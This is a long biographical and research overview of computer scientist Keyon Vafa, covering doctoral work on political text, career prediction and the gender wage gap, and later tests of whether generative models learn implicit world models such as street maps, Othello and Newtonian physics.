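# Keyon Vafa: career and research, from models of political text to tests of what AI models have learned

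## Who is Keyon Vafa, and what posts has Vafa held?

Keyon Vafa is a computer scientist who works on ways to test what AI models have learned. Vafa completed a PhD in computer science at Columbia University in 2023, with a thesis on machine learning for political science and labour economics, and then became a postdoctoral fellow at the Harvard Data Science Initiative.

The Harvard research starts from the observation that a model can do very well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and then fail on real tasks that seem closely related. In a 2026 talk at New York University, *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, Vafa asked what it would mean for a model to acquire "a structural understanding of its domain" and presented methods for testing whether it has one.

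### Directions without a map

A generative model produces sequences by predicting what comes next. One example is a model trained on a large collection of taxi rides, each recorded as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves, such as one block north or one block east. At each step, the model uses the moves so far to assign a probability to every option for the next move, perhaps 70% to north and 30% to east. Training adjusts the model so that the move the driver really made gets a higher probability. The trained model can then write directions for a new trip by selecting a move, adding it to the list and predicting again. A language model is a generative model trained on text, so it predicts words or pieces of words instead of moves.

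The taxi model is not given a street map, but every ride in its data took place on real streets. Vafa's papers call the car's position a state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. The streets set the rules for moving from one state to another. Together, the states and rules make up a world model, and a generative model recovers it if its behaviour follows them. Vafa often calls this world model "implicit" because the designers never build the map in. Elsewhere in AI research, "world model" often means a component that engineers deliberately train to simulate the effects of a robot's or game player's actions.

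The taxi model could make accurate predictions without having learned the map. On a plain grid, going one block north and then one block east leads to the same corner as going east first and then north. A model that has learned the map would allow the same next moves after either route. A model that hasn't may have learned only that drivers usually go north first, and what they tend to do next. After the other route, it might send the car down a street that doesn't exist. If few of the test rides go that way, the mistake barely lowers the average score, but it matters a great deal to a driver who has to detour around a closed road.

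The taxi example also covers foundation models, which engineers train on a large, general dataset and then adapt to many tasks. The taxi model would become one if its owners fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller dataset, for a new task such as estimating fares or travel times. They would be relying on the first round of training to have taught it something about the city that would help with the new task. In a UChicago CS seminar, *Evaluating the Implicit World Models of Generative Models* (2025), Vafa treated models designed for a single task separately from foundation models.

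A tester can look for an implicit world model in what an AI model does or in its representation, the numbers inside the model that encode its input. Vafa distinguished the two in *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, a 2025 talk at Penn in Philadelphia. The New York abstract previewed three separate notions of an implicit world model. Some come from language theory, the mathematical study of which strings of symbols a set of rules allows, and others from the way people understand things. Its examples ranged from medical diagnosis to Newtonian mechanics.

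Vafa described all this to a statistics audience as a problem of statistical inference in Stanford's *Assessing AI's implicit world models* (2026). A benchmark samples a small part of what people might ask of a model, and the tester wants to draw conclusions about the rest. On that view, a high score is evidence, but it is hard to work out what it is evidence of.

### Harvard College and the Princeton Review

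Vafa studied at Harvard from 2012 to 2016 and graduated magna cum laude with a BA in computer science and statistics. Vafa's May 2024 CV lists an internship at Facebook in 2014, on the software behind the company's data science, and another in 2015, as a data scientist on its places team. In 2015 Vafa was also a teaching fellow for Harvard's introductory and advanced machine learning courses, under Ryan Adams and Finale Doshi-Velez, and received a teaching certificate from the university.

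Vafa's first published study came out the same year in the journal *Technology Science*. Written with Haigh, Leung and Yonack, it examined price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different prices for the same thing, in online tutoring for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The tutoring was sold by the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. The study drew coverage from ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, which reported that Asians were nearly twice as likely to get a higher price from the company, and from the *Today* show, which broadcast a segment. Vafa returned to unequal outcomes between groups in doctoral research on the gap between men's and women's wages.

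### A doctorate between computer science and economics

Vafa entered Columbia in 2017 and earned a master's degree in 2018 and a PhD in computer science in 2023. Some accounts give the subject of the PhD as statistics. The confusion is understandable, because Vafa's Harvard BA covers both fields, as does the chair held by David Blei, who supervised the thesis.

Blei, who joined Columbia's faculty in 2014 according to the university, works on probabilistic models of text, images, social networks and many other kinds of data. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation, published in 2003 with Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan, which infers the themes in a collection of documents from the words that tend to occur together, without anyone labeling the themes beforehand. The method assumes a hidden structure that could have produced the words, then estimates that structure from them. Vafa's doctoral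 models of political text and people's careers belong to this tradition. The later work roughly reverses the process, in that the researcher starts with an existing large model and tries to find out what structure, if any, it has learned.

Vafa's thesis committee included two economists, Suresh Naidu of Columbia and Susan Athey of Stanford. Both had written papers with Vafa, Naidu on political text and Athey on careers and wages. The other members besides Blei were the Columbia computer scientists Zhou Yu, who works on language and dialogue systems, and Richard Zemel, who works on machine learning.

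Vafa held a graduate research fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science, from 2016 to 2019, and the Cheung-Kong Innovation Doctoral Fellowship from 2020 to 2022. Between the two, Columbia nominated Vafa for Google's PhD fellowship. On graduation, Vafa received Columbia's Morton B. Friedman Memorial Prize for excellence in engineering.

Vafa also worked in industry during this time, as a research intern at Facebook AI Research in 2017 and a software engineering intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, Vafa was second author of a paper on generative models of discrete data, such as text. The first author was Dustin Tran, another of Blei's students, who became a research scientist at Google. Vafa had therefore worked on generative models themselves, as well as applying models to social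 science, well before moving to Harvard. A 2021 paper with Blei and two others, on finding which earlier words in a text account for a language model's next prediction, was closer still to Vafa's later research.

Outside the degree, Vafa volunteered in 2020 as a data scientist for GetUsPPE, a group that found protective equipment for health workers during the pandemic. Vafa also helped run a series of machine learning talks in New York in 2022 and 2023.

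### The Harvard fellowship

The Harvard Data Science Initiative's directory entry *Keyon Vafa* lists Vafa among the postdoctoral fellows of 2023. These posts are fairly independent. In its call for 2022–2023 fellows, the year before Vafa's intake, the Harvard Data Science Initiative (2021) expected fellows to lead their own research while working with others, including Harvard faculty. It offered two years with a possible third, a salary of $83,232 a year, and $10,000 a year for research and travel.

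Vafa's best-known collaborations were mostly with researchers outside Harvard. The 2024 paper that set out the street-map problem had four other authors. Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist at MIT who came to machine learning from behavioural economics, the study of how people really make choices. Ashesh Rambachan, also an economist at MIT, works on econometrics, the statistical methods used in economics. Jon Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell known for research on algorithms and networks. The fourth, Justin Chen, was a computer scientist at MIT. Vafa is also an affiliate of MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, which makes the collaborations with MIT researchers less surprising.

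Mullainathan has been Vafa's most frequent collaborator, co-writing five papers that Vafa published in 2024 and 2025 at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences. According to ML Anthology's *Vafa, Keyon* and Vafa's homepage, Rambachan co-wrote three of them and Kleinberg two. With two economists so closely involved, it is less surprising that part of this work studies what people expect a model to be able to do after seeing it answer a few questions.

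Vafa continued the earlier research, but the main focus shifted towards evaluating AI systems. Blei's CV (2026) includes a 2025 article by Vafa, Athey and Blei in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on estimating wage disparities with foundation models. In Leverett House's *Keyon Vafa*, an undated profile for the Harvard residence where Vafa had lived as a student, Vafa describes the job as "developing machine learning methods for the social sciences". In another undated version of the profile, the description is "new kinds of evaluation methods for AI systems".

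The new work soon drew press coverage, and Vafa's homepage links to articles from *Nature*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *MIT News* about the 2024 paper. Some summaries overstated the research. According to a November 2024 line on *Keyon Vafa*, a page of news stories at MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, even the best-performing language models "don't form a true model of the world and its rules". Vafa's own wording for the Chicago seminar was narrower: models "can make highly accurate predictions with incoherent world models". A few well-chosen cases are enough to show that this can happen, but the broader statement would need evidence about language models in general.

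### Two workshops

Vafa has also helped to gather other researchers around the subject, as an organiser of two conference workshops.

The first, at NeurIPS in 2024, was on behavioral machine learning. Vafa uses that phrase for the whole research programme, and defines it as building tools to evaluate how AI models understand the world, so that models and people can share an understanding. This shared understanding matters because a model might understand a subject coherently and still mislead its users, if they cannot tell from its answers where it will be reliable.

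The second workshop, Assessing World Models, took place at ICML in 2025 and had a narrower purpose. Its organisers asked for papers of at most four pages from people trying to understand the world models of AI systems. The speakers and panelists did not all come from language modelling, and included Shiry Ginosar of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, whose field includes computer vision. One talk covered using categorical differences to understand and predict how models behave.

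Vafa has also been on the early career board of the *Harvard Data Science Review* since 2023, and wrote an article for it on whether causal inference, the study of what causes what, is compatible with "frictionless reproducibility". This is the idea that researchers should be able to rerun and build on one another's work with almost no effort.

### The present post

In February 2026, Vafa's homepage listed Vafa as being on the 2025–2026 faculty job market, the yearly round in which universities hire new professors. Vafa's talks that winter and spring fit this. After a talk at Stanford in January, Vafa gave two seminars titled "Testing AI's Implicit World Models" in one week of March, at Waterloo in Canada on 23 March and in New York on 26 March. The University of Waterloo's *Testing AI’s Implicit World Models* (2026) and the biography for the New York talk both listed Vafa as a postdoctoral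 fellow at Harvard.

Vafa's last confirmed post is the postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, and the last firmly dated confirmation of it is from March 2026. Blei's CV, updated on 28 May 2026, still lists Vafa as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, but the entry is in a list of former students and may be older than the update. The Leverett House profiles were still online in June and July with the same title, but they are undated. If the terms of the 2022–2023 call also applied to Vafa's intake, a fellowship that began in September 2023 would have reached its three-year limit in September 2026.

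## What did Vafa's doctoral research on text and careers find?

Vafa's 2023 thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for the Social Sciences*, is about models that people can inspect. Part of it covers finding hidden patterns in data, such as the political leanings behind a set of speeches, and another part covers explaining single predictions by models too complicated to read directly. Vafa and co-authors found that word choice alone places US senators on nearly the same scale as their votes do, and that a model trained on millions of résumés predicts people's next jobs better than earlier models. A later paper on the gender wage gap builds on the résumé model and explains how accurate predictions can still lead to a wrong estimate.

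### Political positions from speeches and tweets

Political scientists often describe a politician's position with an ideal point, a number on a scale that usually runs from liberal to conservative. They normally estimate it from votes, so senators who vote alike on many bills get similar numbers. This leaves out anyone who can't vote on those bills, including many presidential candidates. In *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020), Vafa, Naidu and Blei estimated positions from speeches and tweets instead.

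Their model assumes that each text draws on a few topics, and that authors with different politics choose different words for the same topic. The expected number of times that word v appears in document d is:

Σₖ θ(d,k) × β(k,v) × exp(x × η(k,v))

The sum is over the topics k, of which there were 50 for the Senate speeches. θ(d,k) is how much of document d is about topic k, and β(k,v) is how common word v is in that topic for an author in the middle of the scale. x is the author's ideal point, and η(k,v) is how far the word leans to one side within the topic. The actual count varies around the expected count following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts.

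If "gun" has an η of zero in the topic of gun control, for example, everyone who discusses the topic uses the word equally often, because exp(0) is 1. If "constitutional rights" has an η of 0.7, an author at +1 uses it about twice as often as an author at zero, and an author at −1 about half as often. In the real speeches, the model placed "gun violence" and "background checks" towards one end of this topic and "constitutional rights" and "due process" towards the other. It estimated the topics, the leanings of the words and the authors' positions together by searching for values that fitted the word counts, without using votes or party labels. The researchers then interpreted one end of the scale as liberal and the other as conservative.

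Positions estimated from 19,009 speeches in the 2015–2017 Senate had a correlation of 0.88 with positions estimated from votes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 209,779 tweets, the correlation was 0.94. On speeches from the three previous Senates, the model's correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87, while those of two earlier text methods, Wordfish and Wordshoal, were never above 0.69. Some of this agreement comes from the wide gap between the parties. Just sorting senators into Democrats and Republicans would also correlate well with their votes, and placing them within a party is harder.

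Both votes and speeches can give a misleading picture of a senator's views. Bernie Sanders was the 17th most liberal senator by votes but the most liberal by speeches. He had voted against a bill to cut back government surveillance because it didn't go far enough. Thirty Republicans also voted against it, but nearly all of them wanted no cuts. A yes-or-no vote doesn't show that difference, so the speeches are probably the better guide to Sanders's views. Jeff Sessions voted as a conservative, but the model rated his speeches as moderate. He had attacked DACA, a programme that let people who came to the country illegally as children work there. For a speech on the same topics, the model's predicted count of the word "DACA" was 1.04 for the most liberal senator and 0.04 for the most conservative. The model counts words and ignores their order, so his criticism was taken as a sign of liberal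 views.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the model to 45,927 tweets by 19 candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. It placed Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders at one end, and Steve Bullock and John Delaney, two moderates, at the other. The candidates had no shared voting record to compare this order with, so the evidence for it is that it fits their reputations. The researchers left out Andrew Yang, Jay Inslee and Marianne Williamson because they thought their politics were hard to define, and this probably made the task easier.

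### The words behind a prediction

When a language model predicts a word, it is hard to tell which earlier words mattered. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of earlier words that would lead the model to the same prediction. They call this set a rationale. One of their examples is a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty. To predict the word "constitutionality", GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and not words such as "on Tuesday".

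Trying every possible set is impractical, because even 20 earlier words give more than a million sets. The researchers used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It first tests each earlier word alone and keeps the one that makes the predicted word most likely. It then tests each remaining word alongside the words already kept, adds the best one, and repeats this until the predicted word is the model's top choice.

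The algorithm must show the model texts with most of the words missing, but GPT-2 had been trained only on complete texts. When it was given only the word "the" from later in a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". So the researchers fine-tuned it on texts with words removed at random. The fine-tuning didn't make it worse at predicting from complete texts, but strictly speaking, the rationales explain the fine-tuned model, not the original.

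In one test, GPT-2 had to name something, such as a country's capital, given a sentence that mentioned the country and an irrelevant sentence about a dream. The greedy rationales averaged 7.1 words, compared with at least 14.5 for six other methods, which rank words using the model's internal calculations. For 40 examples, the researchers also found the shortest possible rationale by trying every set of words, and the greedy ones were about 1.2 times as long. Only 43% of the greedy rationales avoided the irrelevant sentence completely, compared with 13% for the best of the other methods. A rationale is enough to produce the model's prediction, but a person might not consider every word in it a good reason.

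### A foundation model of careers

Vafa also used the greedy algorithm on careers, which a model can treat much like sentences, with each year's job in place of a word. Economists predict people's next jobs to study unemployment, for example, or to forecast which occupations will grow. They rely on surveys that follow a few thousand people for many years. Because the surveys provide so little data, economists' models usually use just a person's latest job and a few facts about earlier ones.

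In *CAREER*, Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, on 23.7 million résumés from the career planning company Zippia. The model learned to predict a person's job each year from all their previous jobs, choosing among 330 occupations. The researchers then fine-tuned it on three US surveys: the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the 1979 and 1997 groups of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. CAREER makes each prediction in two steps, first estimating whether the person will change jobs and then which job comes next. This suits careers better than text, because people often keep the same job for years but writers seldom use the same word twice in a row.

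The table compares the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model was about what happened next, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a guess among 14 equally likely jobs.

| Survey | People | Standard regression | Best earlier model | Best earlier model with two-step prediction | CAREER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID | 12,000 | 18.97 | 16.21 | 15.23 | 13.88 |
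| Youth survey, 1979 | 12,000 | 15.03 | 12.82 | 12.37 | 11.32 |
| Youth survey, 1997 | 9,000 | 20.81 | 16.20 | 15.11 | 14.15 |

CAREER's perplexity was 12% to 14% lower than that of the best earlier model. When the earlier models also predicted in two steps, the difference fell to between 6% and 9%. The résumés contributed most to CAREER's improvement, but on the 1979 survey, using fewer than 20,000 of them gave no benefit. The model did especially well at forecasting further ahead. After training on data up to 2014, it forecast jobs in the 1997 survey six years ahead with a perplexity 17% lower than the best earlier model's.

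One person in the PSID became a biological technician. CAREER ranked that job as the most likely next move, while two earlier models ranked it 37th and 40th. The greedy algorithm found that three items in the person's history were enough for the prediction: animal caretaker, engineering technician and student. This single chosen example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often such explanations make sense.

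The résumés aren't representative of the American workforce. About 56% of them belong to college graduates, compared with 23% to 29% of the people in the surveys, and manual workers are under-represented. Vafa and colleagues warned that biases from the résumés could remain after fine-tuning, and advised economists to check the model's accuracy for different groups before using it. Researchers have since turned to much larger models. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) used large language models to represent occupations, and also trained its own copy of CAREER, which has only about 5.6 million parameters, or adjustable numbers.

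### The gender wage gap

Women in the United States earn about 80% of what men earn per hour. Economists divide this gap into a part explained by differences in characteristics such as work history, and an unexplained part, the difference in pay between women and men with the same characteristics. To estimate the unexplained part, they predict what a man with each woman's history would earn and compare that with what women with that history earn. The usual models summarise a history by years of experience and a broad category for the current job. *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2023), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, instead used CAREER's representation of the whole history.

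A representation is much simpler than the history it encodes, so it has to leave things out. In an invented example of the trouble this can cause, a company employs 200 men and 200 women. Half of each group are cashiers, who earn $15 an hour, and half are managers. Managers who used to be engineers earn $50, and other managers earn $40. Sixty of the 100 male managers used to be engineers, but only 20 of the 100 female managers did. Men therefore average $30.50 and women $28.50. Work history explains the whole $2 gap, because men and women with the same history earn the same.

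If the representation keeps the current job but drops the previous one, it still accounts for about 95% of the variation in pay, because most of that variation is between cashiers and managers. But it no longer distinguishes one manager from another. Male managers average $46 and female managers $42, so female managers seem to earn $4 less than men with the same history. Cashiers have no gap, so the average gap over all the women is $2, and the entire pay gap looks unexplained.

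Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, worked out the exact size of this bias. With equal numbers of men and women, it is the average over the men of two errors multiplied together:

(expected pay from the representation − expected pay from the full history) × (odds of being a woman from the representation − odds from the full history)

In the invented company, the representation gives $46 and odds of 1 for every male manager. For a former engineer, the full history gives $50 and odds of 1/3, because the former engineers are 20 women and 60 men. The product of the two differences is −4 × 2/3. For the other male managers, the full history gives $40 and odds of 2, so the product is 6 × −1. The cashiers contribute nothing, and the average over all 200 men is −$2, which equals the false gap.

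The formula also shows that a representation can safely drop a fact that affects pay but is unrelated to gender, or one that is related to gender but not to pay. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only to predict pay, so the model can discard a fact that adds little to its accuracy but matters a great deal to the gap.

Vafa and colleagues proposed three ways to fine-tune CAREER so that it keeps such facts. The first trains the representation to predict pay and gender at the same time. In the invented company, this would lead the model to encode who had been an engineer, since that helps to tell male and female managers apart. The second trains the representation on pay and gender in turn. The third predicts each person's pay and gender, then trains a new representation on the differences between the actual and predicted values, so that it captures how the pay gap varies with work history.

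Nobody can calculate the bias in real data, because that would require knowing the true relationship between full histories and pay. The researchers therefore took real histories from the PSID and generated genders and wages for them, with a gender wage gap they had chosen. All three methods estimated this gap more accurately than ordinary fine-tuning.

They then analyzed actual wages, using 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019. Women earned 77.5% as much as men before any adjustment, and 88.6% after adjustment for the usual summaries of work history. Adjusting for the full history raised the figure to between 90.4% and 93.4%, depending on the method. This cut the unexplained gap from 11.4% to between 6.6% and 9.6%, a reduction of 16% to 42%. The 2023 paper had estimated a reduction of about a quarter, which is within that range.

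The researchers preferred the 93.4% figure because its method, which models the gap directly, did best on a check designed for real data. But that method's lead over the one that gave 90.4% was small enough to be due to chance, so the range is a better summary than either end. The standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points understate the uncertainty in each figure because they leave out how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models.

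Predicting wages more accurately did not mean estimating the gap better. CAREER with ordinary fine-tuning explained 51.5% of the variation in wages, compared with 45.5% for the best of the usual models. The two new methods that also predict wages explained 50.3% and 46.8%. Vafa's later tests of world models check for a similar difference between predicting well and having the right structure.

The researchers also looked for facts that the usual summaries miss. Managers who had been computer scientists and engineering technicians earned more than other managers, and 83% of them were men. They may have had different skills, or they may have been engineering managers, for whom the survey had no separate category. The 2023 paper also followed workers over 12 years. The pay gap between men and women widened by about 5% among those who started at ages 25 to 35, mostly because men and women moved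 into different jobs, but it narrowed among those who started at 40 to 50.

None of these figures measures discrimination. As Vafa and colleagues noted, discrimination may already have shaped the jobs people hold, so a gap that work history fully explains could still be unfair. An unexplained gap could come from differences the survey doesn't record. In slides for the 2023 conference, Vafa, Blei and Athey called their estimates "descriptive, not causal". The estimates also depend on comparing men and women with similar histories, so the researchers excluded people whose gender the model could predict from their history with more than 99% confidence.

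Vafa and colleagues published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. They suggested using the same fine-tuning to estimate causal effects, because the unexplained gap has the same mathematical form as the average effect of a treatment on the people who receive it. They also thought it could be adapted to make language models' answers to survey questions more representative of the population.

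## How did Vafa and colleagues test whether models learn the world behind their data?

Vafa and co-authors have published two tests for implicit world models. The 2024 test compares a model's predictions after different routes to the same state. The 2025 test examines what a model learns when researchers fine-tune it on a small new task. In most experiments, models that predicted almost perfectly did badly on these tests, though one Othello model scored almost perfectly. Three papers from February 2026 dispute, explain or extend the results.

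### Why valid moves prove little

Researchers had often tested for a world model by checking whether a model's predicted moves were legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a variant of Connect 4 to show how misleading this check can be. In the variant, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is dropping a disc into a full column.

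A model could ignore the board and give every column the same probability. If the board has 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full at only one of those 1,001 heights. None of the seven columns is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. The model's moves are therefore legal in more than 99% of states, although it contains no information about the game.

The paper proves that a model that always allowed exactly the legal moves would have recovered the rules. But a model can come very close to that and still be far from recovering them, because two different boards may allow the same moves for many turns. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in language theory, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one board and illegal from the other. For one pair of Connect 4 boards, the shortest such sequence has four moves, but nearly 9 × 10²⁷ sequences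 of 29 moves are legal from both.

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, where each move leads to exactly one next state. Street maps, board games and simple logic puzzles all qualify. Vafa and colleagues used it to define two measures:

- **Compression** checks that two routes to the same state allow the same continuations. The tester has the model continue from the first route 30 times, then checks whether it also accepts those continuations after the second. It accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. One rejection is enough for the pair of routes to score zero.
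- **Distinction** checks that different states allow different continuations. It looks at the shortest sequences that are valid from one state and not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a paper by other researchers, lists both measures in a survey of ways to evaluate world models.

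### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The taxi records used in the street-map experiment gave only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers generated the routes. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on the shortest route for each ride, another on the shortest routes under randomly generated traffic, and a third on random walks unrelated to the rides. The first model found the shortest route for new trips 97% of the time.

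In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The location probe is a simple model trained to predict the current intersection from the transformer's representation. For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with random legal moves and let it continue from there.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid next turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
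| Location probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

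All three models did well on the older tests, in the top two rows. The models trained on shortest routes did badly on the new measures, though part of this may come from their training, which taught them to avoid turns that lead the wrong way. A threshold can't distinguish those turns from ones that don't exist. The detours are stronger evidence, because the models responded to them with routes that a driver couldn't follow.

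The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states, yet it completed 97% of its routes when half of its moves were replaced. So a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model will fail in practice. Distinction scores better predicted which models could handle detours, although three models are too few to be sure.

The scores also depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both parts of distinction. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. No threshold gave a perfect result, so the conclusion that the model hadn't fully recovered the map is more reliable than any single score.

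Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's directions. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one fit the directions. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's mistakes were not just random.

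### Othello and logic puzzles

The clearest evidence that a transformer can pass these tests came from Othello. Vafa and colleagues evaluated two models from an earlier study by Kenneth Li and others. The model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves, only 5% of its games remained valid. The two models had scored about the same on the older tests. Random games probably helped because they cover many positions that good players never reach.

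The researchers also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. In these puzzles, the state is the set of seating plans that fit all the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B), although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

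GPT-4's score of 0.21 also makes it look less consistent than it was. The researchers gave it two descriptions of the same state and asked whether each of five further statements was possible. It failed if its answers for the two descriptions differed on even one statement. If disagreements were independent, agreement on about 73% of the statements would give a score of 0.21. That is still poor for a model that had solved all the complete puzzles.

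### Learning from a few examples

The 2024 test examines a model only at its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested what a foundation model learns from a little new data. Many rules can fit a few examples, and a learning system's tendency towards some of them over others is called its inductive bias. A model that has learned a city's streets should tend towards rules that depend on where the car is, regardless of the route it took.

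The taxi model can illustrate their test, the inductive bias probe. Suppose the researchers colour every intersection red or blue at random. They fine-tune the model on 100 routes, each labelled with the colour of its final intersection, and then have it predict the colours for other routes. They repeat this 100 times with new colours, starting from the original model each time. They check whether routes to the same intersection get the same colour and whether routes to different intersections tend to get different ones. The second check is needed because a model that always predicted red would pass the first. They can't score accuracy, because the examples don't determine the colour of an intersection that never appeared in them.

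One experiment involved movement along a short line. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compared it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The state is the pad the frog is on, but the model gets only the calls. Models did well with two or three pads but worse with more. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for agreement within a state and 0.68 for differences between states, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. Its predicted moves were still always legal. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

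On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The researchers found a likely reason by fine-tuning models to reproduce the whole board. The boards the models produced were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. Models were also more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same moves. Training on next moves seems to have taught the models only as much of the board as they needed to predict those moves, much as in the Connect 4 example.

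Vafa and colleagues also claimed that models with better scores adapt better to other tasks, such as judging which Othello player has more pieces, but their figures don't support this. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75% to 96%, yet its inductive bias scores were no better than those of a transformer with no such training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. The paper reports the sizes of the correlations between a combined score and performance on three tasks (0.46 to 0.97), but not their signs. Its tables imply that the correlations with accuracy are negative, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score, and the claim still needs a better test.

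### From orbits to forces

In the physics experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions as well as Johannes Kepler did has also learned Isaac Newton's laws. Kepler could predict those positions from the shapes of the planets' orbits. Newton later explained the orbits with laws that also applied to many other problems.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (small units of data). It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's physics, a solar system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. When they fine-tuned the model on small tasks based on this state, it often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and gave different predictions when the states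 were similar.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its star. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

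A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so a model can't easily infer the mass from the planet's positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In another version, they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the model still failed.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaved as if it used a different law for each sample. That goes a little too far, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. If no simple formula fits the model's predictions, a search for one may return a different formula for each sample. The results do show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

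A smaller experiment tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't say that they were forces, so the models had to infer this. One value would then have been enough to calculate the others, because within a single system the force is a constant divided by the squared distance. The experiment therefore tested whether the models would apply Newton's law, which was surely in their training text, without being told to.

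A 2025 robotics blog article on the research, *Can Large Language Models Figure Out the Real World?*, quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

### Does the failure come from the model or the test?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that the transformer had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed that encoding. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged. They read the force from the model's representation with a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. In 50 tests under conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the model's own predictions correlated with it at 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so much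 of the computation had taken place in the transformer rather than in the probe.

They found that fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of planets' speed and distance, and they blamed narrow data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits one of Vafa's experiments, which used only our solar system. But the five false laws came from a model fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with stars of different masses, so narrow data can't be the only cause.

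The probe also failed in some cases. Its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and its predictions for Uranus were off by about 70%. Its best formula contained Newton's 1/r² and a leftover term, while two simpler formulas had no 1/r².

Internò and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can make a model seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. The original model predicted a supernova simulation poorly, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the energy they were looking for. After fine-tuning, the model's predictions of that energy reached a correlation of 0.71, apparently because it had learned the task from scratch during fine-tuning.

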